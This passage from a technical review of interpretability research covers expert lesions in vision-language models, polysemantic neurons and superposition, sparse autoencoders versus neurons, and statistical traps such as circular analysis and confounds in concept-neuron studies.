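An ordinary ablation removes a component at every token, so it can't show whether the model needed it while processing the picture, reading the question or writing the answer. Ge and colleagues introduced the scoped lesion, which removes experts only at chosen positions. If $M_{l,e}$ is 1 for each expert $e$ in layer $l$ that belongs to the chosen set and 0 for the others, the mask at position $p$ is

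$$m_{l,e}(p)=\begin{cases}M_{l,e} & \text{if } p \text{ is in the chosen scope}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The scope is either the image tokens or the text tokens. The text tokens include the question, the markers around the image and the generated answer. When the scope is the image tokens, an expert in the set is unavailable to the patches of a dog photograph but still available to the question "What animal is this?"

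Ge and colleagues took the 16 experts in each layer of Qwen3-VL that image tokens used most, 768 in total, and divided them into 344 vision-exclusive experts and 424 dual-use experts, which text also used. The two groups received almost the same share of image-token routing, 16.5% and 17.7%. Removing the vision-exclusive experts lowered the average score on eight image tests by 0.7 points, while removing the dual-use experts lowered it by 31.5. Removing the dual-use experts only at image positions lowered the average by 1.0 point, and removing them only at text positions lowered it by 30.0.

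The dual-use experts therefore matter almost entirely where the model processes the question and answer. Removing them also lowered accuracy by 22 points on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions without pictures, so they aren't specifically visual.

The table shows the changes for the three models in percentage points, averaged over the five main picture tests. The figures for Qwen3-VL's dual-use experts therefore differ a little from the eight-test averages.

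| Experts removed | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-exclusive, all positions | −0.8 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Random sets of the same size, all positions | −2.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Dual-use, image positions | −1.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Dual-use, text positions | −34.8 | −1.3 | −10.2 |
| All routed experts, image positions | −3.0 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
| All routed experts, text positions | −45.0 | −37.2 | −37.0 |

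The large difference between image and text positions for dual-use experts appears only in Qwen3-VL. In all three models, removing the vision-exclusive experts does little harm, but silencing every routed expert at text positions does a lot.

However, heavy damage at text positions is to be expected, because the model writes its answer there and damage would ruin the answer however well the model had processed the picture. Silencing every expert at text positions cut Qwen3-VL's accuracy on ARC-Easy from 98.5% to 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. More surprisingly, Qwen3-VL lost only 3 points when every expert was silenced at image positions, although image tokens outnumbered text tokens by 18 to 1.

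Qwen3-VL can still process pictures without the experts at image positions. The vision encoder processes the picture before it reaches the decoder, and the decoder's attention layers still work at image positions. Attention can also carry visual information to the text positions, where the experts are still available.

Gemma-4, by contrast, lost 25.5 points when its routed experts were silenced at image positions, even though an ordinary MLP block in each layer stayed active. Ge and colleagues don't know why. Narrow routing doesn't fully explain the drop, because Kimi-VL lost only 3.8 points in a version that used about as few experts for images as Gemma-4 does. Another possible explanation is that each image token in Gemma-4 needs more processing, because the model represents a picture with at most 280 tokens, compared with 1,280 in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in Kimi-VL. Checking this would require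 a separate test.

#### The exception for reading

Reading text in pictures was the only ability that depended on experts at image positions in all three models. When Ge and colleagues silenced all of these experts, accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, fell by 11.7 points in Qwen3-VL, 16.7 in Kimi-VL and 55 in Gemma-4.

But Ge and colleagues found no special group of reading experts in Qwen3-VL. They removed the 32 experts in each layer that image tokens were most often routed to, which together received half of those tokens' routing assignments. Accuracy on TextVQA did not fall when the tokens could be routed to other experts instead. Qwen3-VL seems to need some experts at image positions to read, but it doesn't much matter which ones. They call this degeneracy.

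#### Where the preference for images comes from

The router may send image tokens to the vision-exclusive experts more because of how developers train it than because those experts have any visual function. Developers usually use load balancing, which pushes the router to spread tokens over all the experts. Since image tokens are numerous, the router can easily even out the load by sending them to experts that rarely process text.

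Kimi-VL has an adjustable load-balancing correction that stays active after training. When Ge and colleagues set it to zero, the number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, but accuracy changed by no more than 5 points on any test, which was within the noise. So the correction created most of the apparent specialisation but had no measurable effect on accuracy.

They also trained Qwen3-VL further on text alone to see whether the unused experts would start processing text. These experts did so to a large extent only when load balancing forced them to. Text was then routed to them about as often as to any others, but the model didn't get better at text, and its score on each of four 40-item vision tests fell by at most three items.

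#### What this means for single neurons

These results don't transfer directly to concept neurons. An expert is a whole MLP block with many neurons, and its "response" is the share of tokens the router sends to it, not the size of an activation. An ordinary MLP block has no router or load balancing, so something else must make its neurons respond more to some inputs than to others. Also, when researchers remove an expert, the router can send its tokens to another one, but nothing automatically replaces a removed neuron.

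Preferring images to text is also a much broader property than responding to dogs. A few of the 727 experts might matter a lot for one kind of object, but Ge and colleagues didn't test individual concepts. Averages over broad benchmarks would hide such an effect, just as overall accuracy hid the importance of the bed unit.

The method would transfer to neurons selected for Indian culture more easily than the results would. Researchers could switch these neurons off only on the image tokens, and then only on the tokens of the question and answer options. If switching them off on the image tokens caused most of the loss of performance, the neurons would probably be processing the picture. If most of the loss came from the text tokens, it would be harder to interpret, because the neurons there might be responding to Indian names in the options or to visual information that attention had carried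 over from the image tokens.

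## What follows if one neuron takes part in many concepts?

Ablation tests are easiest to interpret when each neuron takes part in only one concept. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores features (properties of the input, such as "contains a dog") as overlapping directions, so that it can represent more features than it has neurons.

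### Two neurons, three features

Suppose that a layer has two neurons but has to store three features, A, B and C. It represents each feature as a pair of activations, and the three pairs point in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad C=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

A picture that contains only B gives neuron 1 an activation of −0.5 and neuron 2 an activation of 0.87. (Negative activations this large can occur in a gated decoder, but not in CLIP.) A later layer can read out a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. For this picture, the readout is 1 for B and 0 for A and C, which is correct.

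Two neurons can therefore store three features perfectly if only one is present at a time. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readouts for A and B are each 0.5 instead of 1. This interference causes few errors if the features are rare. For example, two independent features that each occur in 1% of pictures occur together in only one in 10,000.

The table shows what happens to the readout of each feature when it is the only one present.

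| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 2 set to zero | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Feature A looks localised to neuron 1, because zeroing that neuron removes all of A's readout and zeroing neuron 2 removes none. But no ablation affects B without affecting C equally. Zeroing neuron 2 gives pictures of B and C the same activations, (−0.5, 0), so later layers cannot respond differently to them.

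A selectivity score can hide this problem. Neuron 2's activation is 0 on A, 0.87 on B and −0.87 on C, so its mean activation difference is highest for B. Zeroing it removes three quarters of the readout for both B and C and leaves A's unchanged. If only A and B were tested, this result would seem to confirm that it is a B neuron.

Which feature looks localised also depends on how the directions line up with the neurons. If we rotate the directions for A, B and C by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71), (−0.97, 0.26) and (0.26, −0.97). The angles between them haven't changed, so a later layer can read the features out just as well. But zeroing neuron 1 now removes 93% of B, half of A and only 7% of C. B looks localised in neuron 1 and C in neuron 2, while A is split between them.

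Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features stored as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles, so they don't interfere, yet neuron 1 responds to both. The survey therefore defines superposition by feature directions rather than by neurons. The directions must overlap, and some readout of a specified type must recover each feature to a specified accuracy.

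The type of readout matters because features that share a neuron can interfere with each other. One neuron can store two rare features, one as positive values and the other as negative. As the features become rarer, a readout that sets negative results to zero recovers almost all of the variation in both, while a purely linear readout never recovers more than half.

### A CLIP neuron for yachts and convertibles

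Gandelsman and colleagues described CLIP neurons in words, based on the neurons' effects through later attention heads, and many of these neurons were polysemantic. For neuron 2914 in layer 9 of CLIP ViT-B-32, the top words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effects showed cars and boats.

If a researcher selected this neuron for yachts, switched it off and used other boats as the control, the test would miss any damage to how well the model recognizes convertibles. The culture study has the same gap, because Zhao and colleagues tested each set of neurons on 24 other cultures but not on unrelated subjects such as vehicles.

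Whether concepts are unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. When Gandelsman and colleagues used full descriptions instead of single words, the leading descriptions for neuron 2914 included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a celebrity endorsing a brand. These and the yacht could belong to one concept, such as luxury. But another leading description, of the folds in a Bullmastiff's neck, is harder to fit into that concept.

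They also varied the number of texts used to describe each neuron from 4 to 128, and approached CLIP's original accuracy only with 128. A neuron with one concept might need many texts if none of the available ones described that concept well, so this result does not mean that each neuron has 128 concepts.

Their better evidence comes from the images they built to fool CLIP. If the neurons that distinguish ships from trucks also contribute to unrelated words, then adding the things those words name to a picture of a ship might make CLIP classify it as a truck. They scored each word $j$ by

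$$w_j=\sum_n \gamma_{n,j}\,\langle v,\,r_n\rangle$$

where $v$ is the difference between the text vectors of the two classes, $r_n$ is the direction of neuron $n$'s effect, and $\gamma_{n,j}$ is the weight of word $j$ in that neuron's description. They then generated pictures from the 25 highest-scoring words.

On average, CLIP misclassified 5.7 out of 100 ship pictures as trucks, but it misclassified none when the researchers chose words directly by their similarity to $v$, without using neurons. This suggests that the neurons reveal some confusions that the words' meanings do not. The advantage was less clear for birds and frogs. CLIP misclassified an average of 8.0 images with the neuron-based method and 5.0 with the word-based method, but the standard deviations over three runs were 4.5 and 2.9.

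The scores combine 100 neurons, so these errors don't show that any particular neuron has several concepts.

### Can polysemanticity be measured?

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to measure polysemanticity in the image classifier ResNet-50. For each channel, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and used CLIP to sort them into two to five clusters. They then scored how well separated the clusters were ($S$), how closely the clusters matched the images' class labels ($Q$), and how clearly CLIP could name each cluster ($D$).

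Clusters can appear by chance, so they compared each score with a null distribution, the scores expected if there were no real structure. They converted the result into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning chance level, and multiplied the three:

$$\text{PSI}=\hat S\,\hat Q\,\hat D$$

A channel at chance level on all three therefore has an index of 0.125. The index distinguished real channels in the network's last stage from null data almost perfectly (0.987, where 0.5 is chance). The index was also higher in the last stage than in the previous one.

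The index may not measure polysemanticity. The null distribution for $S$ comes from randomly rotating the patches' CLIP vectors, but a rotation leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the clusters should be just as well separated afterwards. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that $\hat S$ alone distinguished real from null data perfectly, which a rotation can't explain. Comparing each channel with patches taken from many different channels would be a better test.

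The naming score measures the gap between the best and second-best name for each cluster, but it doesn't measure whether different clusters have different names. Two clusters that both clearly showed dogs could score as well as one cluster of dogs and one of cars.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. Gupta and Kumar's rankings of channels using 40 and 50 patches per channel had a correlation of only 0.42. When they changed CLIP's text encoder, the new naming scores had a correlation of 0.21 with the originals.

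They also tested ten high-scoring channels by replacing the patch that activated each one most. A patch from the same cluster raised the channel's activation, while a patch from its other cluster lowered it. They interpret this as evidence that the clusters are real, but a channel that responds strongly to two concepts should respond to patches of either.

Any measure based on the strongest activations also depends on the threshold researchers choose. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that choosing images above a threshold tends to favour those just above it. Changing the threshold slightly can therefore replace many of the examples and change what the neuron seems to respond to.

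### Do larger models have cleaner neurons?

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found that the share of neurons dedicated to a single concept shrinks as models grow, even though larger models have more neurons and so might be able to give each concept its own. They studied Rosetta neurons, which have similar activation patterns in independently trained models. To find them, they ran two models on the same inputs and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. Two neurons matched if each was the other's most correlated neuron.

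In vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, including OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the number of matches followed a power law:

$$R=c\,N^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.5\text{ to }0.7$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by 60%. Language models showed the same pattern. In untrained networks, the method found few matches and no trend with size, so the pattern is not simply a product of having more neurons to compare.

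One test for polysemantic neurons had GPT-5.4 judge whether the 20 images that most activated each OpenCLIP neuron shared one coherent visual feature. In larger models, the proportion of neurons judged to have a single feature was higher among Rosetta neurons and lower among the others.

These judgements rely on the strongest activations, but a neuron whose top 20 images are similar may respond more weakly to other things. Rosetta neurons may also look cleaner because neurons with one clear feature are easier to match. The changes with size are more informative.

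Dravid and colleagues explain these changes as competition for a limited number of neurons. Suppose that the usefulness of the $r$-th most important feature is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$, and that $s_r$ measures how cleanly a single neuron represents it. The network then maximises

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. In the best solution, the most important features get fairly clean neurons and the rest share. The number of clean features grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$, which is slower than the number of neurons. This fits the results, although a different account of how features compete might fit them too.

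Some individual neurons are very selective. In Pythia-6.9B, a text-only model, Dravid and colleagues used one Rosetta neuron to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the JavaScript it found with the share of its selections that were JavaScript, was 0.98 out of 1. A non-Rosetta neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than random selection, which scored 0.06.

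If these trends hold in the decoders of vision-language models, a fixed cutoff such as the top 1% may include more mixed neurons as models grow, but the very best neurons for a concept may become more specific to it.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features themselves. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active on any input:

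$$x\approx b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is a feature's direction, $f_j(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. The set of directions is called a dictionary. In the two-neuron example, an ideal SAE would learn the directions of A, B and C. A researcher could then remove B completely by subtracting its part of the sum. The subtraction would change nothing on a picture containing only A or only C, because $f_B$ would be zero. No ablation of the two neurons can remove B completely and also leave those pictures unaffected.

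Pach and colleagues tested SAEs on CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). They introduced a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another. They rescaled each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, giving $\tilde a_n$ for image $n$. A separate image encoder, DINOv2, supplied the similarity $s_{nm}$ between each pair of images. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how active the unit is on both images:

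$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That would give very selective units scores close to zero, but Pach and colleagues report scores of up to 1.00, so they presumably used the weighted average.

The score agrees fairly well with human judgement. In 1,000 comparisons, people saw the 16 images that most activated each of two units and chose the more similar set. The majority choice matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 to 94% when they differed by more than 0.8.

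In the last layer of CLIP ViT-L, the original units had an average score of 0.01, compared with 0.16 for the features of a Matryoshka SAE (which learns nested dictionaries) with the same number of units. About 90% of that SAE's features scored higher than the original units. In wider SAEs, the best feature reached 1.00, but the average never exceeded 0.23 in any layer. The best score is not very informative, because a wider SAE has more chances of an extreme score, and a feature that responds only to two nearly identical photographs would score almost 1.

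The comparison with the original units is less favourable to SAEs than it looks. These units are coordinates of the residual stream or of CLIP's output, not MLP neurons. Their scores averaged 0.0135 in every layer tested and barely varied between units. When Pach and colleagues used CLIP instead of DINOv2 to compare the images, the average was about 0.48 in every layer, and also in a different model, SigLIP. These values are probably just the average similarity of any two images.

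For example, suppose that 1% of images show dogs, and that a coordinate's rescaled activation is 1 for dogs and 0.5 for everything else. Pairs of dog images make up only 0.04% of the total weight, so the score is close to that of random images, even though the coordinate responds more strongly to dogs than to anything else. If its activation were 0 for everything else, the score would depend only on the dogs. The measure therefore favors units that are inactive on most images, which SAE training encourages. A fairer test would compare SAE features with MLP neurons and count only activations well above each unit's usual level.

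#### Steering LLaVA and CLIP

Pach and colleagues also changed single SAE features to test whether this affected a generative model's output. They inserted an SAE after the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, gave the model a blank white image, and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a feature associated with pencils on all image tokens, the poem mentioned pencils more, until it was about nothing else. When they set a knife feature to negative values, LLaVA left the knives out of its description of a picture but still mentioned the strawberries and the cutting board.

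They then tested 1,000 features on the white image, asking for a one-word description each time. Steering raised CLIP's similarity between the word and the feature's top images from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names averaged 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the increase was about half the gap between them. This is good evidence that many features can influence the answer in the expected direction. But they did not steer the original units for comparison. Also, a feature that can make LLaVA mention pencils when strongly amplified isn't necessarily the one it normally uses to recognise them.

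Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compared features with neurons in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They amplified each feature or neuron and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. If amplifying a feature moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words, the score is close to $1/n$, so their threshold of 0.10 corresponds to about ten words.

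In the deeper layers, typically 10% to 15% of both neurons and SAE features were steerable. However, features in layer 11 reached about 550 words, compared with about 50 for neurons. Joseph and colleagues conclude that SAE features give much better control.

Much of this advantage may come from having more SAE features than neurons. The sample was a quarter of the units of each kind, which seems to mean about 12,000 features. A layer of this version of CLIP has only 3,072 MLP neurons, so the sample included 768 of them. This works out to about one word for every 22 features and one for every 15 neurons. SAE features reached more concepts in total, but the average feature wasn't more useful than the average neuron.

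A steerable unit can also be polysemantic. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that raises "carrot" and "organization" equally would score about 0.5, well above the threshold. Steering was still useful in practice, since suppressing selected SAE features made CLIP more resistant to typographic attacks.

The features weren't always sparse, either. In one of their SAEs, 300 to 700 features were active on a typical image patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in SAEs for the language model GPT-2. Pach and colleagues limited their SAE to about 20 active features per image, but this made its reconstructions less accurate. In the setting they discuss, it reproduced only 66.8% of the variance in CLIP's activations, so a study of its features would miss anything the model uses in the remaining third.

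### Different training runs find different features

Unlike a model's neurons, an SAE's features depend on how researchers train the SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026) explains that two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings, but different random starting values, often learn substantially different sets of features. The paper also warns that one proposed remedy, the archetypal SAE, appears more stable only because the compared runs shared the same starting values.

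*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that in language models, a large group of features reappears across runs and a smaller group doesn't. Longer training did not remove the unstable group. When the researchers trained SAEs on a transformer with random weights, the stable group nearly disappeared, so stability seems to reflect something the model has learned. Even features that don't reappear can have plausible descriptions, so a researcher who finds a "dog feature" with convincing pictures should check whether a second SAE finds it too.

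According to Shi and colleagues' survey of superposition, SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

How many units a concept occupies also depends partly on the SAE, including the size of its dictionary. A small SAE might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one splits it into poodles, huskies and terriers. Removing the general dog feature would impair recognition of all dogs, but removing the poodle feature might affect only poodles. Sometimes a general feature also fails to activate on examples covered by a more specific one, which researchers call absorption. For example, a dog feature might not activate on poodles because the SAE has a separate poodle feature.

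*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the inconsistency to how an SAE calculates feature activations. An SAE uses one quick calculation for every input, similar to the readout in the two-neuron example. When A and B are both present, that readout gives 0.5 for each, although the neuron activations (0.5, 0.87) are exactly 1 × A + 1 × B. If the SAE then adjusts its directions to fit the wrong values, the errors can affect the whole dictionary.

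Their method, ConSDL, instead searches for the best sparse combination separately for each input:

$$f(x)=\arg\min_{f\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert x-b-Df\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

where $D$ contains the current directions and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method prefers few active features. The penalty makes the activations too small, so the method estimates them again without it, keeping only the features it has already selected. It then updates the directions, while discouraging features that are active together from becoming too similar.

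Choi and colleagues first used artificial data, for which they knew the correct features. With 3,072 equally common features in 768 dimensions, a standard type of SAE found directions with an average similarity of 0.98 to the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. With about 12,000 features, the average fell to 0.18. ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried.

On two vision models and two language models, ConSDL's directions were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six SAE methods, and its feature activations were 35.9% more consistent. These improvements are substantial, but they would be smaller if ConSDL were compared with the best of the six methods.

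Consistent directions can also be wrong. In the artificial data, methods that found more consistent directions also recovered the correct ones better, with a correlation of 0.90, but those data were sparse sums of fixed directions. If a real model represents some information differently, every run might produce the same misleading dictionary.

### Why neurons may still be the right units

Neurons avoid these problems because they are parts of the network itself. Two laboratories that study the same model will be studying the same neurons, and together these neurons reproduce the MLP's computation exactly. The network's nonlinear function also acts on each neuron separately, which isn't true of an arbitrary set of directions.

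Suppose the network in the two-neuron example applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to each neuron. With the original directions, B changes from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), while C changes from (−0.5, −0.87) to (0, 0) and disappears. If we first rotate all three directions by 90 degrees, B disappears and C survives. The rotation made no difference to a linear readout, but it now changes which feature the network loses. Training may therefore tend to align important features with individual neurons. Researchers call neuron directions that are favored in this way a privileged basis.

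Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neurons are practical units for tracing a computation. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced all the others with their averages. Their measure of success was

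$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{selected})-m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all})-m(\text{none})}$$

where $m$ is the lead of the correct verb form over the wrong one when the selected neurons, none, or all of them keep their original activations. If the lead is 4 points in the intact model, 0 with every neuron at its average and 3.8 with only the selected neurons active, faithfulness is 0.95.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and replacing their activations with average values removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct form. Achieving the same result with SAE features took a similar number of features. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the MLP's output coordinates, which have no nonlinear function of their own. Selecting from those coordinates required about 100 times as many units.

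These results weaken the case for switching to SAE features by default, but they come from a narrow task with closely matched sentences. It is unknown whether so few neurons would be enough to recognise a dog or a culture in a picture. Even when a small set of neurons is enough for a task, each neuron can have more than one meaning. Some of the 200 neurons might distinguish "parent" from "parents" in this task and do something unrelated in other texts. Similarly, CLIP's neuron 2914 could be an important part of how the model recognises yachts, even though it also responds to convertibles.

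## How can the choice of data and neurons create a false result?

A decoder has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and by chance some will respond more strongly to any chosen set of pictures than to others. If researchers pick out those neurons and then measure their selectivity on the same pictures, they will seem to have found concept neurons even if none exist. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) use the term "double dipping" for using the same data to select what to analyse and to analyse it. An analysis is circular when its assumptions, including the rule for selecting data, distort its results.

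### 5,000 dog neurons by chance

Take 500,000 neurons, none of which responds to dogs, and 20 pictures with a dog and 20 without. Each neuron's activation has the same average in both groups and varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}}\approx 0.316$$

If these differences follow a normal distribution, the top 1% average 2.67 standard errors above zero. The top 5,000 neurons will therefore seem to respond to dogs more strongly than to other pictures, by 2.67 × 0.316 ≈ 0.84 standard deviations on average. The best single neuron will typically reach about 1.5 standard deviations. On 40 new pictures, the average difference for the same 5,000 neurons will be about zero.

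More pictures reduce the false difference, but with 200 in each group it is still 0.27. Testing each neuron for statistical significance isn't enough either, because about 25,000 of the 500,000 neurons would pass at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers could keep the chance of even one false positive below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of one in ten million.

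If the neurons do differ in their true selectivity, circular analysis exaggerates a real effect. For example, if the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 across neurons, the top 1% of neurons will show an average difference of 0.88 on the pictures used to select them but only 0.08 on new ones.

The same thing can happen when researchers select neurons by their contribution to the correct answer and then remove those contributions. Suppose each neuron's contribution varies randomly between pictures around an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.001 points. The 5,000 neurons with the highest average contributions over 20 pictures might then contribute about 0.0006 points each, or 3 points together. Removing these contributions would lower the correct answer's score by an average of 3 points on those pictures, which could change many answers. On new pictures, removing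 the same neurons' contributions would change the score by about zero on average.

### When to split the data

Circular analysis was common in brain imaging. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 functional MRI studies that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%) and could not tell whether another 20 had one. They did not conclude that all these studies were wrong, because a study's main claim may not depend on the circular part, and some distortions may have been small.

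The usual remedy is to select neurons on one part of the data and test them on another, but researchers have to split the data before selecting. Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) using all the data from an experiment, then divided the data to train and test a classifier. The classifier seemed to identify both the kind of object a person was looking at and the judgement they were making about it, with over 90% accuracy. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the judgement, and to about 75% for the kind of object. Someone studying a vision-language model would make the same mistake if they ranked neurons using all the pictures, then split the pictures to train and test a dog classifier on the top neurons.

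The bias can also affect a comparison that was not directly used in the selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then compared A with B on the same data. They found a significantly stronger response to A in 20 of 100 simulations, whereas a valid test would produce about 5 such results. Similarly, neurons selected because they respond more to dogs than to cars may seem to respond more to dogs than to cats on the same pictures.

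Even selecting neurons for their overall activity can create a false result. Suppose a researcher has 200 pictures of dogs and 20 of cats, adds each neuron's average activation on dogs to its average on cats, and keeps the top 1%. The average for cats is much noisier, so a high sum usually means that the neuron happened to respond strongly to these 20 cats. If the neurons were like those in the first example, the selected ones would seem to respond about 0.5 standard deviations more strongly to cats than to dogs.

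*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, describes a version of this error in which researchers group neurons by their activity before an experimental manipulation, then find that the low-activity group has become more active. The increase can be due to chance, because some of those neurons just happened to have low activity in the first measurement. A study of fine-tuning could produce the same false result if it grouped neurons by their response to one set of dog pictures before training and measured the change on another set afterwards.

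The two parts of the data also need to be independent. Several questions about one photograph, or several photographs of one dog, should all go into the same part. Splitting leaves less data for each step, but cross-validation can make up for some of this. Researchers divide the pictures into, say, five parts, select neurons on four and test them on the fifth. They then repeat this with each part as the test, and must select the neurons again each time.

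### Differences that new data reproduce

Testing on separate data corrects for chance, but not for a systematic difference between the groups of pictures. Suppose 90% of the dog pictures and 30% of the others show grass. A neuron that activates at 1 on pictures with grass and 0 on pictures without it will average 0.9 on the dog pictures and 0.3 on the others. This difference of 0.6 will appear in both halves of the data, although the neuron does not respond to dogs.

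Writing in the images can be a confound. The culture study by Zhao and colleagues uses English translations, but its photographs may still show local writing on street signs or packaging. A neuron that responds to Amharic script could therefore be mistaken for one that responds to Ethiopian culture. Colour can mislead in a similar way, for example if one country's pictures mostly show food and another's mostly show buildings under a blue sky.

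The number of image tokens can also create a false difference between cultures. Qwen2.5-VL turns a picture 448 pixels square into 256 image tokens and one 896 pixels square into 1,024. Suppose that a neuron is active on 50% of image tokens and 10% of text tokens, whatever the subject, and that each question has 44 text tokens. Its activation probability across all tokens is 44.1% with the small pictures and 48.4% with the large ones. If one country's pictures were large and the others' were small, the neuron would seem to respond more to that country, by 4.2 percentage points. This is almost three times the standard deviation between cultures that Zhao and colleagues found for an average neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

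Researchers can prevent this error by resizing all pictures to the same size and analysing image and text tokens separately. To control for other confounds, they can compare pictures that differ only in the concept, such as a photograph of a dog and a copy with the dog edited out. Since a neuron might respond to traces of the editing, they should remove other objects from some pictures as a control. If editing is impractical, they can balance the groups, for example by including the same number of pictures with grass in each, but this works only for confounds they have thought of.

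A network can show reproducible selectivity without having learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it lay in a brain scanner. Standard analyses of the time did not correct for the number of tests, so they found voxels that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, a text model, using random weights instead of trained ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of BERT's activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted this with some success on separate data.

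Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but the classifier may still succeed, because even random weights can preserve some information about which words a sentence contains. Similarly, a neuron with random weights might respond to red, and so reliably distinguish strawberries from bananas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. If the copy contains equally selective neurons, the selectivity of the original neurons is not evidence that training produced them. This control is more useful for selectivity scores than for ablations, because a random network can't do the task even before any neurons are removed.

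### Recording only correct answers

The culture study kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, and this kind of filter can create a confound that wasn't in the original pictures. For example, a study might start with 100 pictures of dogs and 100 of cats, half of each being close-ups. Suppose the model recognises 45 of the 50 close-ups of each animal and 45 of the 50 distant cats, but only 15 of the 50 distant dogs. Close-ups then make up 75% of the dog pictures that are kept and 50% of the cat pictures. A neuron that responds to any close-up of an animal would therefore seem to prefer dogs, and the same result would appear in a second set of pictures filtered in the same way.

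In a culture benchmark, the questions a model answers correctly about an unfamiliar country may mostly be about famous landmarks or require no local knowledge. To check whether this matters, researchers can select neurons using only correctly answered questions, then using all questions, and compare the results. They can also choose correctly answered questions so that each country has the same mix of topics and difficulty.

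### Choosing the version that worked

Researchers who look for concept neurons have to choose a score, a cutoff and a set of layers. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* uses the word "vibration" for an effect's sensitivity to such choices. If an effect is very sensitive to them, researchers can easily find a version of the analysis in which it is significant, perhaps without noticing how many versions they have tried.

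A researcher who tries four scores, five cutoffs and four groups of layers has 80 versions of the experiment to choose from. Suppose that none truly affects accuracy, and that each measured loss of accuracy has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the versions were independent, the largest measured loss would average about 4.9 points. Many versions would share neurons, so the largest loss would usually be smaller, but still biased upwards. Selecting neurons on separate pictures wouldn't prevent this, because the researcher would still be using the test pictures to choose the version.

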